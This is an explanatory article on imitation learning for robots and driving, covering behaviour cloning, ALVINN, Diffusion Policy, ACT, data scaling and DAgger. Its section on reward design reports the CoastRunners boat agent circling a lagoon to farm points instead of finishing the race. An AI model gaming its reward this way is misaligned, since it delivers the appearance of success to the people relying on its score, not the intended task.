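# Learning from human demonstrations: imitation learning and reinforcement learning from demonstrations

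## What it means to teach a machine by showing it

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of someone doing it, called demonstrations. The demonstrator is usually a person but can be another program. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions, receives a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes the two as different ways for a human expert to help, by grading the system's behaviour in reinforcement learning and by performing the task in imitation learning.

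Many tasks are much easier to perform than to grade. Most adults can drive across town, but they would soon get stuck if asked to write a formula that scores any possible drive. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, describe driving and tying knots as behaviours that people can demonstrate but struggle to define a reward for by hand.

### The trouble with writing a reward

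A reward function that scores driving has to balance arrival, crashes, fuel, traffic law, passengers' comfort and the safety of nearby cyclists. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) gathered 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, studied ten closely and could work out total scores for nine. Seven of those nine reward functions gave a higher score to a car that drives well until it crashes halfway than to a car that never leaves its parking space.

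An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a car earns one point per metre and loses 100 points for a collision. On a 1,000-metre trip, staying parked scores 0, and driving 500 metres into a wall scores 400. If the penalty is raised to 2,000, the crash scores −1,500, which is correctly worse than staying parked. But a car that completes three trips in five and crashes on the other two still averages 0 (0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 1,500), so a car that crashes slightly less often scores better than a parked one. Knox and colleagues also ran this second calculation on the nine published rewards. By their rough estimate, even under the strictest, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American 16- or 17-year-old and still score as well as a parked one.

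These were research projects, and Knox and colleagues say that one of them, a racing game, should not be judged by road standards. Lenient penalties can also be defended on the grounds that, if collision penalties are heavy, a learner that still drives badly may correctly learn that its best policy is never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers could instead start the learner from a reasonably good policy, which demonstrations can help provide. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) searched the literature and found no comprehensive way to validate a driving reward, apart from a set of eight manual checks that are hard to carry out.

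The best-known reward failure comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game on which OpenAI trained an agent. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe it in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress round the course. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but scored about 20 percent more than human players on average.

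Google's AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) attributes the CoastRunners case to a badly designed shaping reward. Shaping means giving points on the way to a goal to make learning easier. It is harmless if the bonus for each move equals the change in some fixed measure of how good the boat's situation is, because the bonuses then cancel out over a lap that ends where it began. The targets in CoastRunners gave points again on every lap, so circling became the best available policy, and more training would not have corrected it.

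Clark and Amodei's first suggested remedy was to learn from demonstrations. Nearly every human player tries to finish the race, so an agent that imitated them would try to finish it too, without anyone having to write down that finishing matters.

### Terms and notation, through one drive

Suppose a computer steers a van on a two-lane road, setting the steering ten times a second. The *state* s is everything about the van's situation at one step that affects what happens next, such as its position in the lane, its heading and speed, the bend ahead, and the cars nearby. The *action* a is what the driver does in that state, here the angle of the steering wheel. A *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions, and π(a | s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s. The demonstrator's policy is written π_E, where E stands for "expert", the usual word in the literature, although a demonstrator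 need not be skilled.

The *horizon* T is the number of steps in the task. A one-minute drive at ten decisions a second has T = 600. Written out in order, the states and actions of one drive form a trajectory, τ = (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_T, a_T). A *reward function* R gives a number R(s, a) for each step, and the value of a policy is the total it collects, averaged over all the drives that could result:

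J(π) = E[ R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

We take the average E because the same policy meets different traffic on different days. Reinforcement learning searches for the π with the highest J(π), which requires R.

Imitation learning starts with a dataset D of demonstrations, a list of pairs (s, a) that record the action a the demonstrator took in each state s. The simplest way to use D is *behaviour cloning*, which treats each state as an input and the recorded action as the output to predict. It looks for the policy π that makes the recorded actions most probable by maximising the sum of log π(a | s) over D, which does not involve the reward R.

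Each policy π produces its own mixture of states, written d_π. A careful driver spends nearly all the time in the middle of the lane, while a drunk driver often ends up on the verge. Notation varies between fields, and Osa and colleagues follow control engineers in writing x for the state and u for the action. Recordings rarely hold the whole state. For example, a dashboard camera shows the lane but not a motorcycle in the blind spot, which the driver may have seen in the mirror.

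### How people record demonstrations

Much of what an imitator can learn depends on how the demonstration was recorded. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, reviews the recording methods used for robots and identifies which quantities each one measures and which someone has to guess afterwards.

Remote operation records more than other ways of demonstrating a task. In the leader–follower arrangement, the operator moves a pair of small arms and the robot's arms follow; the ALOHA system did this at low cost for two-handed tasks. The recording contains what the robot's cameras saw and the commands it received, in the same form that a policy will later have to issue. Images and commands still miss a lot about contact. A camera may not show whether a grip is firm, so some projects add force sensors and even microphones. An arm can also fall short of its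 commanded target, so a careful recording keeps both the command and the resulting motion. Operators find the work awkward. Gao and colleagues report that in AutoRT, a project that collected robot data in unfamiliar buildings, attempts under human remote control succeeded 82 percent of the time, so even the "expert" data included many failures.

A person can also take hold of the robot's arm and guide it through the motion while sensors in the joints record its path. This requires no joystick and no mapping from human movements to robot movements, because the robot itself makes the motion. But the recording doesn't include the motor commands the robot would need to make the same motion unaided, and the teacher's hands tend to appear in the camera's view. A person can also demonstrate a task without the robot, using a hand-held copy of its gripper with a camera attached.

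Video of people is far more plentiful but much less complete. It shows the order of steps in a task and the objects used, but it contains no robot actions. Software has to infer those from the pixels, then map a human hand onto a gripper with different proportions and joints. The video also doesn't record forces. Training on it can still help. Gao and colleagues cite EgoScale, which trained a model on 20,854 hours of human video with action labels and raised success rates on a many-jointed robot hand by about 54 percentage points compared with no such pretraining. EgoScale still needed some data that aligned human and robot movements.

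Driving logs are easy to collect, since a car can store its camera images, steering and pedal positions while someone drives it to work. But they contain few examples of danger. According to *ReSim* (2025), human driving logs lean so heavily towards safe driving that simulators built mainly on them do a poor job of showing the crash that should follow a bad action. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) describes a similar problem for the learner. Competent drivers rarely come close to breaking a rule, so a model trained on their logs never sees a near-violation.

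Written text is also a demonstration if we treat the text so far as the state and the next word as the action. This suits language models unusually well because the writer and the model have the same actions available. But the text contains only the finished product, without the abandoned drafts, the facts the writer looked up, or what the writer knew but did not bother to say. A robot can learn what a cup is from text and captioned pictures, but these contain no forces, timings or commands.

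### ALVINN and the missing mistakes

The gap in driving logs has been known for about as long as the field has existed. ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a small network that steered the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, trained the first version on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each paired with the correct steering, because collecting enough real pictures looked impractical. People often overlook this and describe ALVINN as learning from a human driver from the beginning. The first version drove the van along a 400-metre path through campus woods at half a metre per second. Pomerleau hoped to train the next one on live human driving, but he already foresaw that a network trained only on accurate driving would not learn how to return to the middle of the road after a mistake.

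By 1990 he had made the switch, which he described in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. The tiny new network took in a camera picture of 30 by 32 pixels, passed it through five intermediate units and produced a steering direction on a row of 30 output units running from sharp left to sharp right. While a person drove the van at about four miles an hour, the network received the latest picture as its input and the driver's current steering as the right answer, so this was behaviour cloning in the exact sense above. After about five minutes it could take over, and it went on to drive at up to 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road that were not in its training.

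Copying alone would not have solved the problem. A competent driver keeps to the centre, so every picture in D shows the road from the centre. When the network drives, a small error might put the van half a metre to the left, where the road appears in a different part of the picture. Nothing in training resembled this, so there is no particular reason for the next steering command to be right, and if it is wrong, the next picture will be even less familiar. The better the demonstrator drives, the fewer examples D contains of how to recover from such errors.

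Pomerleau used software to create the missing examples. From each real picture it produced 14 altered ones, shifted sideways by up to 1.25 metres and rotated by up to six degrees, to show what the camera would have seen if the van had been out of position. To find the correct steering for each altered picture, he took the point on the road that the driver had been steering towards, a fixed distance ahead, and calculated the steering that would bring the displaced van to it. Each moment of ordinary driving therefore produced 15 training examples, 14 of which showed how to recover from errors the driver had not made.

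Pomerleau also worried that a long straight stretch would make the network forget how to take bends, so he kept a pool of 200 recent examples and replaced 15 of them each round. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a version in which ten of the 15 discarded examples were the ones the network had already learned best. He picked the other five at random so that the driver's occasional bad steering would not build up in the pool.

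ALVINN's problem is an example of *distribution shift*, in which the situations a system encounters in use differ from the ones it learned from. A cloned policy learns from states drawn from d_{π_E}, the demonstrator's mixture, but acts in states drawn from d_π, its own. Ordinary supervised learning mostly avoids this problem. A program that mislabels one photograph does not change the next one, whereas a steering error changes what the camera sees next. This shift, caused by the imitator's own actions, is the one that matters most for imitation, but the world can cause a shift too. Pomerleau once trained a network on a faint dirt road with a ditch along its right side. The network drove well until he sent it back the other way, when it began to swerve from side to side because it had learned to rely on the ditch, which was now on the left.

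The fabricated pictures worked because keeping to a road is mostly geometry. Pomerleau, not the driver, supplied that geometry: he knew where the camera sat above the ground, so he could compute both the view from half a metre to the left and the steering needed to return. Computing how an oncoming lorry would react if the van drifted into its lane would have been much harder. Engineers still use the idea, with better tools. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) reports on a steering policy trained in a simulator built from real human driving. One version of the simulator re-projects recorded images, much as Pomerleau did, and the other uses a network to generate them.

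A policy cloned without recovery examples will not necessarily fail. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) reports that, in a driving simulator, a cloned policy left the road, steered back and continued along its route, although its training data held no demonstrations of recovery. Each recording did begin up to 25 centimetres and three degrees off line, but these errors were far smaller than those the policy recovered from. The paper describes the recovery as a qualitative observation and claims no mechanism, so it is still weak evidence.

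### Four views

Researchers hold roughly four views on how to use demonstrations. Some think copying is enough, given a large and varied supply of recordings. Others would let the learner act and have the demonstrator correct it in the situations it gets into, which collects real versions of the examples that Pomerleau had to make up. A third group treats behaviour as only evidence of what the demonstrator wants, which the machine should infer and then pursue. The fourth view uses demonstrations as a head start for trial and error, which again requires a reward that is hard to write. Which view looks best depends on questions that are still partly open: how fast an imitator's errors grow over a long task, whether it learns the demonstrator's reasons or just whatever happened to accompany them (like the ditch), whether anyone can infer a person's goals from their behaviour, and whether an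 imitator can do better than the people it copies. Language models have also made it pressing to know what imitation contributes to their training and whether a system that imitates people is any safer for it.

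## The view that copying with enough data is enough

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes behaviour cloning as a dominant way of teaching robots to handle objects. One practical reason to use it is that it needs no reward, so nobody has to decide how many points to deduct for a crash. It also needs no exploration. Gao and colleagues point out that trial and error on a real robot uses up time, energy and hardware, often needs a person to reset the scene, and can break things. A cloned policy learns from recorded demonstrations, so the robot does not have to move during training.

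Copying also doesn't require anyone to write down the physics. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) taught the two-armed ALOHA robot to open the lid of a small condiment cup. An engineer planning that motion would need a model of how the cup tips when a finger nudges it and how the lid bends when the finger pries it up. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues argue that "learning the manipulation policy is much simpler than modeling the whole environment", since a policy only has to react to where the cup and lid are now.

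Training tends to be stable too, because the recording supplies a fixed target for each example, whereas in reinforcement learning the examples change whenever the policy does. If a cloned policy is not good enough, the obvious next step is to record more demonstrations.

### The objective, and two ways round a crate

With θ for the adjustable numbers inside the network, the cloning objective amounts to minimising

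L(θ) = − Σ log π_θ(a | s)

over the dataset D. How well this works depends on which distributions π_θ can express. The simplest network outputs a single number for each state, say a steering angle f(s). To turn that number into a probability we can treat it as the centre of a bell curve with a fixed width σ. Then −log π_θ(a | s) equals (a − f(s))²/2σ² plus a constant, so minimising L(θ) is the same as minimising the squared error.

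Squared error goes wrong when people solve the same problem in different ways. Suppose a crate is lying in the van's lane. Half the drivers steer 20 degrees left (−20) and half steer 20 degrees right (+20). If the network outputs the angle c, its average squared error is

½(c + 20)² + ½(c − 20)² = c² + 400

This error is smallest at c = 0, which means steering straight into the crate. The error there is 400, compared with 800 for copying either group of drivers exactly. More demonstrations would not help, because a million drivers who split evenly have the same average as ten. If 70 percent of the drivers go left, the output with the lowest error is −8 degrees, which probably still hits the crate.

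A policy that outputs a probability for each option, here left, straight and right, does not have this problem. If it gives left and right a probability of one half each, its average log-probability on the drivers' actions is ln 0.5, or −0.69. If it gives 90 percent to straight ahead and 5 percent to each side, the average is ln 0.05, or −3.00, so the same objective that led to a crash now strongly favours going round.

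The van steers ten times a second, so a policy that draws a side afresh each time will swing back and forth while both ways round are still open. The chance of drawing the same side five times running is one in 16. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem on Push-T, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target and can go round the block on either side. One earlier method could not keep to one side, and two others favoured one side over the other. The paper's own method, also called Diffusion Policy, used both sides about equally often. It kept to one side within each attempt because it generates a whole sequence of actions together.

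### Diffusion Policy: from noise to a movement

Diffusion is the method behind many image generators. Chi and colleagues used it to generate actions instead of pictures. Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a recorded sequence of actions A⁰ and the camera images O that came just before it.
2. Pick one of K noise levels at random, and add random noise ε of that size to the actions.
3. Give the network the images, the noisy actions and the noise level k, and have it estimate the noise.
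4. Adjust the network to reduce the squared error between ε and its estimate ε_θ(O, A⁰ + ε, k).

To act, the robot starts with a sequence A^K of pure noise. The network estimates the noise in it, and the program subtracts part of that estimate and adds a little fresh noise. It does this K times:

A^(k−1) = α(A^k − γ ε_θ(O, A^k, k) + fresh noise)

A fixed schedule sets α, γ and the amount of fresh noise at each step. The last step produces A⁰, a clean sequence of actions.

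Squared error is harmless here, though training with it sent the van into the crate before, because the network now also sees a noisy version of the action. Suppose the noisy steering angle is −12 degrees. If the noise has a typical size of 40 degrees, this angle could easily have come from either group of drivers, and the best estimate of the original is about −3 degrees. If the typical size is 10 degrees, the angle almost certainly came from someone who went left, and the best estimate is about −19.7 degrees. So a sequence that leans left early on moves further left as the noise shrinks, and likewise for the right. The random start largely determines which side the van takes, and very few sequences end in the middle.

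Chi and colleagues also explain why a diffusion policy trains more steadily than an older approach, the energy-based policy. An energy-based policy gives each action an energy E and a probability e^(−E)/Z, where Z is the sum of e^(−E) over all possible actions. Nobody can compute Z exactly, so training relies on rough estimates that make it unstable. A diffusion network instead learns the slope of the log-probability as the action changes. Z is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect this slope and training doesn't need to estimate it. When Chi and colleagues trained an energy-based policy for comparison, its success rate varied so much during training that a user would have had to test many saved versions on the robot to find a good one.

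The robot carries out only part of each sequence before it looks again and generates another. Carrying out eight actions at a time worked best on most tasks. With fewer, the movement became less consistent, and with many more, the robot was slow to react to anything unexpected. Ten rounds of noise removal took about a tenth of a second on an ordinary graphics card.

In 2023, Diffusion Policy achieved an average relative improvement of 46.9 percent over the best earlier methods across 15 tasks. On a real Push-T table, after training on 136 demonstrations, it succeeded in 95 percent of 20 attempts, while the best versions of two rival methods succeeded in 20 percent and 0 percent. Its inventors ran the tests themselves, as is normal in robotics, and most of the tasks were simulated.

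### ACT: predicting in chunks

ALOHA takes commands 50 times a second, so a task that lasts 8 to 14 seconds contains 400 to 700 actions. Zhao and colleagues designed a policy for it called ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), which predicts the next k actions together. In the notation above, it learns π_θ(a_t, …, a_(t+k−1) | s_t) instead of π_θ(a_t | s_t). With k = 100, a 700-step task becomes seven decisions, so the arm has fewer chances to drift away from the states in its training data.

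Chunks also help with pauses. An operator may stop for a moment halfway through a task. A policy that predicts one step at a time then learns to keep a motionless arm still, and it may never move again. A chunk longer than the pause also includes the movement that follows.

ACT handles variation in human strategy differently from Diffusion Policy. During training, a second network, the encoder, compresses the recorded chunk into a short code z, which can hold the operator's style, such as where the two hands met. The policy receives z along with the camera images and joint positions, and learns to reproduce the chunk. Since z indicates which style to copy, the policy has less need to average over all of them. A penalty keeps z close to a standard bell curve, which limits how much information it can hold. When the robot acts, there is no recorded chunk to encode, so the program discards the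 encoder and sets z to zero, the middle of the bell curve. ACT therefore always produces the same actions in the same situation.

Finally, ACT can smooth the robot's movement by predicting a new chunk of actions at every step. Several chunks then usually include an action for the current step, and the robot carries out a weighted average of these actions, with the most weight on the oldest prediction.

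Zhao and colleagues tried ACT on six real tasks, with 25 attempts at each after 50 demonstrations (100 for the cable tie). It slotted a battery into a remote control 96 percent of the time, put on a shoe 92 percent, opened a zip bag 88 percent, opened the cup 84 percent and hung up a piece of tape 64 percent. It threaded a velcro cable tie only 20 percent of the time. The rival methods they tested on these tasks completed none of them.

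They also tested parts of the design by removing them. In simulation, without smoothing, average success rose from 1 percent when ACT predicted one action at a time to 44 percent when it predicted chunks of 100. When the demonstrations came from people, training without the style code reduced success from 35.3 to 2 percent. Removing the code made almost no difference when the demonstrations came from a program, because the program did the task the same way every time and there were no different strategies to average. This is good evidence that averaging is a real problem in human data, and that a better-designed clone can avoid much of it.

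### Four cloned policies on one cheap arm

The 2023 tests used different robots and tasks, so they do not show which design is better or how many demonstrations each needs. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) compared ACT, Diffusion Policy, and the newer SmolVLA and π0.5 on a single arm that costs a few hundred dollars.

The newer systems are *vision-language-action models*. They take a network already trained on images and text and add a part, often called the action expert, that outputs robot movements. Their input is a written instruction as well as camera pictures. SmolVLA and π0.5 both generate 50 actions at a time by flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion and also turns noise into actions step by step. Before learning a new task, SmolVLA trains on recordings from other robots shared by hobbyists and laboratories, and π0.5 trains on a much larger collection.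 This earlier training is also mostly imitation, so these models rely on copying at both stages. The hope is that demonstrations from other robots can replace some of the demonstrations of the new task.

The task was to pick up a green ball and put it in a basket within 30 seconds, while two red balls lay nearby. Each policy trained on the same 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 demonstrations, and faced the same ten arrangements of the balls. Over the whole study the arm made 1,340 scored attempts. These are the successes for the four main versions:

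| Policy | 12 demos | 25 demos | 50 demos | 100 demos | 200 demos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| π0.5 | 16 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| SmolVLA | 2 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Diffusion Policy (idle start removed) | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 25 of 50 | 6 of 30 | 12 of 30 |

ACT's results fit the view that copying works with enough data. With 12 demonstrations, the gripper usually closed in the wrong place. With 25 or 50, it usually reached the ball but often lost it, and with 100 or more, it reached the ball almost every time and nearly always delivered it. π0.5 did far better than ACT when demonstrations were scarce, so its earlier training clearly helped, but it had no measurable advantage with 100 or 200.

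π0.5's flat results might come from too little training rather than a limit on what it could learn. Cowling trained each policy for the same number of steps however many demonstrations it had, so with 200 demonstrations π0.5 trained on each camera frame only about twice. The comparison also covers one task on one arm, in dimmer light than the demonstrations, and the person who scored the attempts knew which policy was running. Repeating a test of ten attempts with the same trained policy changed the score by two on average. In contrast to these results, Cowling cites a 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues in which π0, the predecessor of π0.5, did best on a suture-following task with 160 demonstrations.

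Small choices in training could matter more than the amount of data. π0.5 succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts when only 0.07 percent of its weights were trained, and in 130 of 200 when the whole action expert was trained on the same demonstrations.

In the oddest failures, the arm never moved. The operator had typically waited 2.8 seconds before starting each demonstration, and Diffusion Policy trained on these recordings failed to start in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut the waiting from the recordings, it failed to start in 15 of 150. SmolVLA, which trained on the uncut recordings, stayed still in 94 of 200. In a sense these policies had copied correctly, since the operator also stayed still in that position.

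Chi and colleagues argued that predicting whole sequences protects a policy from pauses. Cowling suggests that this protection fails when the pause is longer than the sequence. Diffusion Policy predicted about 1.6 seconds ahead, which is shorter than the usual pause, while ACT predicted 3.3 seconds ahead and never froze. But π0.5 predicted no further ahead than SmolVLA and never froze either, so sequence length can't be the whole explanation.

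### A thousand tasks in a day

In *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, published in *Science Robotics*, Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025) taught one robot arm 1,000 everyday tasks from a single demonstration each. Recording all the demonstrations took 17 hours. The arm then succeeded in 78.25 percent of its attempts at those tasks with the objects in new positions, and in 68 percent of its attempts at 100 further tasks with objects for which it had no demonstrations. These results may look like a major success for cloning.

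But MT3, the method behind these numbers, keeps the demonstrations in memory and looks one up for each task, so it is not behaviour cloning in the usual sense. Given an instruction such as "open the bottle", it finds the stored demonstrations of that skill and picks the one whose object is closest in shape and position to the object on the table. It estimates how the new object is rotated relative to the one in the demonstration, moves the gripper to the matching starting position, and replays the recorded motion without further visual feedback.

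Dreczkowski and colleagues compared MT3 with cloning in a separate set of 3,450 attempts. Their plain cloning policy was a descendant of ACT that learned whole movements with one network. MT3 with three demonstrations per task did better than that policy with 50. It also beat mixed methods that used cloning for either the approach or the contact. Di Palo and Johns (2023), from the same laboratory, had made this argument before in *On the Effectiveness of Retrieval, Alignment, and Replay in Manipulation*, where they called end-to-end cloning from camera images "notoriously inefficient".

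Some of the study's results still favour cloning. MT3 improved quickly up to about ten demonstrations per task and had nearly levelled off by 50, while plain cloning was improving faster between ten and 50. Cloning also benefited from a wider variety of tasks, doing about as well with 150 demonstrations spread over 50 tasks as with 600 demonstrations of 12 tasks. Dreczkowski and colleagues expect plain cloning to overtake MT3 once data is plentiful, but they did not run the experiment far enough to test this.

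They give the plausible reason that MT3 has to choose one recording to replay, so it cannot produce a movement halfway between two recordings or correct itself once the replay has begun. It had trouble with plugs, which need to line up to the millimetre, and with cloth, which moves differently each time. A cloned network can in principle combine what it learned from many demonstrations and react to what its cameras show.

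### More rooms or more recordings?

Robot datasets are already large by the standards of the field. Dreczkowski and colleagues report that RT-1, an early multi-task robot model, was trained on about 130,000 demonstrations, and they estimate that similar systems have used between 175 and 250 demonstrations per task. Open X-Embodiment, a shared collection, holds over a million recordings from 22 types of robot. Whether copying with enough data is enough depends on how quickly performance improves as such collections grow, and on which kind of growth helps.

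*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* measured how the performance of Diffusion Policy changes with data, using more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 attempts on real robots. Its two main tasks were pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad. The researchers varied the number of rooms, objects and demonstrations separately, and tested every policy in rooms or with objects it had not seen. Testers scored each attempt, with credit for partial success. The researchers did not rely on how well a policy predicted recorded actions, because that often did not match how it behaved on the robot.

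The gap between the policy's score and a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law:

1 − score = β · N^α

where N is the number of different rooms and objects in the training data and α is negative. Under such a law, each doubling of N removes the same fraction of the remaining gap. More demonstrations in the same rooms helped at first and then hardly at all. With 8, 16 and 32 pairs of a room and an object, performance levelled off at 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or about 50 for each pair. So the first recordings in a new kitchen are worth much more than the next hundred in an old one.

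Using the resulting recipe, four people spent an afternoon recording two further tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, in 32 settings with 50 demonstrations in each. Across all four tasks, the policies succeeded between 85 and 92.5 percent of the time in eight unfamiliar rooms with unfamiliar objects. These results are probably the best evidence here for the simple version of the view, although they are self-reported and each policy performed only one task.

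The last few percent of performance seem to require a lot of data. The researchers used one of their power laws to predict that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 room-object pairs. At 50 demonstrations each, that is almost 60,000 demonstrations of putting a mouse on its pad. However, they fitted each power law to only six points and left the prediction for others to check.

The results also depended on data other than robot demonstrations. On the water-pouring task, the policy scored 0.90 when its vision network was first trained on a large set of ordinary images and then fine-tuned for the task, but 0.03 when the same network was trained on the demonstrations alone. Enlarging the vision network helped, but enlarging the part that generates actions did not.

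### Learning from video of people

If variety matters most, video of people is an appealing source of training data, because people have filmed themselves in far more kitchens than any robot will visit. One way to use it is to train a vision network. Gao and colleagues describe R3M, which does this by matching clips with descriptions and learning which frames belong close together in time. The network learns features useful for handling objects, but not what commands to send to a motor. That still takes robot data, as it did in EgoScale, or some other way of turning visual features into actions.

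People recorded all the demonstrations in the scaling experiments with hand-held grippers, which are a compromise between video and remote control. Software still had to reconstruct each gripper's path from its camera's view, which worked for about 90 percent of the recordings. The robots learned to work in unfamiliar rooms, although the demonstrations involved no robot.

### What its supporters concede

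The people who report these successes are fairly open about their limits. Cowling tested no new objects or rooms, so ACT's 37 successes in 40 attempts show only that it can learn one task in one place. The scaling experiments tested new rooms and objects, but the objects came only from familiar categories, such as another bottle or towel. The researchers did not test new tasks because they thought that would require data from thousands of tasks. Gao and colleagues add that recognising a new cup is not enough for a robot to work out how to grip it, and that one robot arm may be unable to make a movement that another can.

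Long tasks are harder still. In the cable-tie threading task, a robot using ACT picked up the tie in 92 percent of attempts, held it with both grippers in 40 percent, and got it through the loop in 20 percent. Even a robot that completes each stage 90 percent of the time, but cannot recover from a failure, will finish a ten-stage task only about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). Most tasks in the scaling experiments had two or three stages, and those in the thousand-task study involved a single interaction with one object. Dreczkowski and colleagues propose linking such short skills with a separate planner, which would have to choose the next skill even when the last one had left objects slightly out of place.

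## The view that the learner must be corrected in its own mistakes

If an object is slightly out of place, a robot trained by behavioral cloning can end up in a state that none of its demonstrations show. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, argued that a learner should train on the states its own policy reaches (d_π), which it will face in use, rather than on those the demonstrator reaches (d_{π_E}).

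This is circular, because nobody can collect the states a finished policy will reach before that policy exists. Their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), deals with this by working in rounds:

1. Record the demonstrator doing the task, and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the latest policy do the task, and record the states it reaches.
3. Have the demonstrator say what they would have done in each of those states.
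4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep whichever policy did best in testing.

Pomerleau had to create ALVINN's off-centre pictures artificially and calculate the correct steering for each. With DAgger, the van's camera records these pictures when the van drifts off centre, and the driver supplies the correct steering, so the method also works for tasks where nobody can calculate the correct action.

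The first few policies are usually poor and may spend most of a round in states that a better policy would never visit. Ross and colleagues therefore let the demonstrator take some of the actions. At each step of round i, the demonstrator acts with probability β_i and the learner acts otherwise, but the dataset always records the action the demonstrator would choose. In the first round β₁ = 1, so the demonstrator takes every action, as in ordinary demonstration. After that, β can shrink gradually or drop straight to zero. The theory only requires the average of β over all rounds to approach zero, since otherwise the learner would keep training on states it reaches only with the demonstrator's help.

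### Why it counts as "no-regret" learning

In online learning, a learner chooses a policy in each round, then finds out how much loss it suffered. Its *regret* is the difference between its average loss and the average loss of the best single policy it could have used throughout, chosen with hindsight. A method is *no-regret* if this difference approaches zero as the number of rounds N grows:

(1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π_i) − min_π (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π) → 0

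For DAgger, ℓ_i(π) measures how much π disagrees with the demonstrator in the states reached in round i. The first term, the learner's average loss, therefore measures how much each policy disagrees with the demonstrator in the states it reached itself (ignoring β). If regret is close to zero, this average is close to the loss of the best policy in hindsight. At least one policy in the sequence must do as well as the average, so at least one agrees well with the demonstrator in the states it reaches.

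DAgger always picks the policy that best fits all the data so far, a strategy called Follow-the-Leader. This strategy is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex, meaning roughly that it curves upwards like a bowl around a single lowest point. Simple linear controllers can meet this condition, but deep networks generally do not, so the theorem motivates using DAgger with them but generally doesn't guarantee that it will work.

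Low regret can also be misleading. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, describe a racing game where the track splits into a paved road and a muddy one. If an early policy takes the muddy road, most of the new labels will be about driving through mud. The learner can then agree with the demonstrator almost everywhere and still make the wrong turn. They prove that in some settings cloning finds the best policy given unlimited data, while DAgger has some chance of never finding it. Their proof uses policies that can only go left everywhere or right everywhere, and they note that using a more flexible policy is one way to avoid the problem.

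### What one mistake costs

Agreeing with the demonstrator is only useful if it leads to good performance. Suppose each step of a task costs between 0 and 1, and let ε be the average probability that the learner's action differs from the demonstrator's, in states the learner reaches. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that

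cost(learner) ≤ cost(demonstrator) + uTε

The proof uses a series of hypothetical drives in which the learner steers for the first t steps and the demonstrator steers for the rest. The demonstrator steers the whole drive when t = 0, and the learner does when t = T. The difference in cost between these two drives is the sum of the differences between neighbouring drives, such as those with t = 6 and t = 7.

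Those two drives are the same for the first six steps, so they reach the same distribution of states. At step seven, the demonstrator acts in one drive and the learner in the other, and the demonstrator controls both after that step. The costs are equal if the two choose the same action, and the extra cost is at most u if they don't. The expected difference is at most u times the probability that they disagree at that step, and adding this up over all T steps gives a bound of uTε.

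For the one-minute drive with T = 600, the extra cost is at most 30 if the error rate is 1 percent and u = 5. This value of u would suit a wide road, where the driver can correct a steering mistake within a few steps. On a cliff road, one wrong action could ruin the rest of the drive, so u could be as large as T. The bound then grows with T², as the worst-case bound for cloning does.

For DAgger itself, ε becomes the error of the best policy in hindsight, the bound gains a small constant term, and the guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. If no available policy can match the demonstrator across all the states collected, the bound will be weak however many rounds are run.

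### A kart, a plumber and some handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on three problems, including the racing game Super Tux Kart. A person demonstrated steering on a track that floats in space, and a simple linear controller learned from a 25-by-19-pixel version of the screen. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. The cloned controller did not improve with more laps, because most of them looked alike and showed no recoveries. With SMILe, an earlier method that chooses at random among policies from different rounds, the kart still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell off after five rounds, and never did after 15.

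The demonstrator in Super Mario Bros. was a planning program that could see the game's internal state and simulate the results of its moves. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned Mario had no examples of what to do when standing against one, and often got stuck there. DAgger put Mario in that position during training, and the planner showed how to get out. The best version, which halved β each round, covered an average distance of 3,030 on stages about 4,250 long. Dropping β straight to zero gave an average of 2,980, perhaps because Mario spent much of the early rounds stuck in one place.

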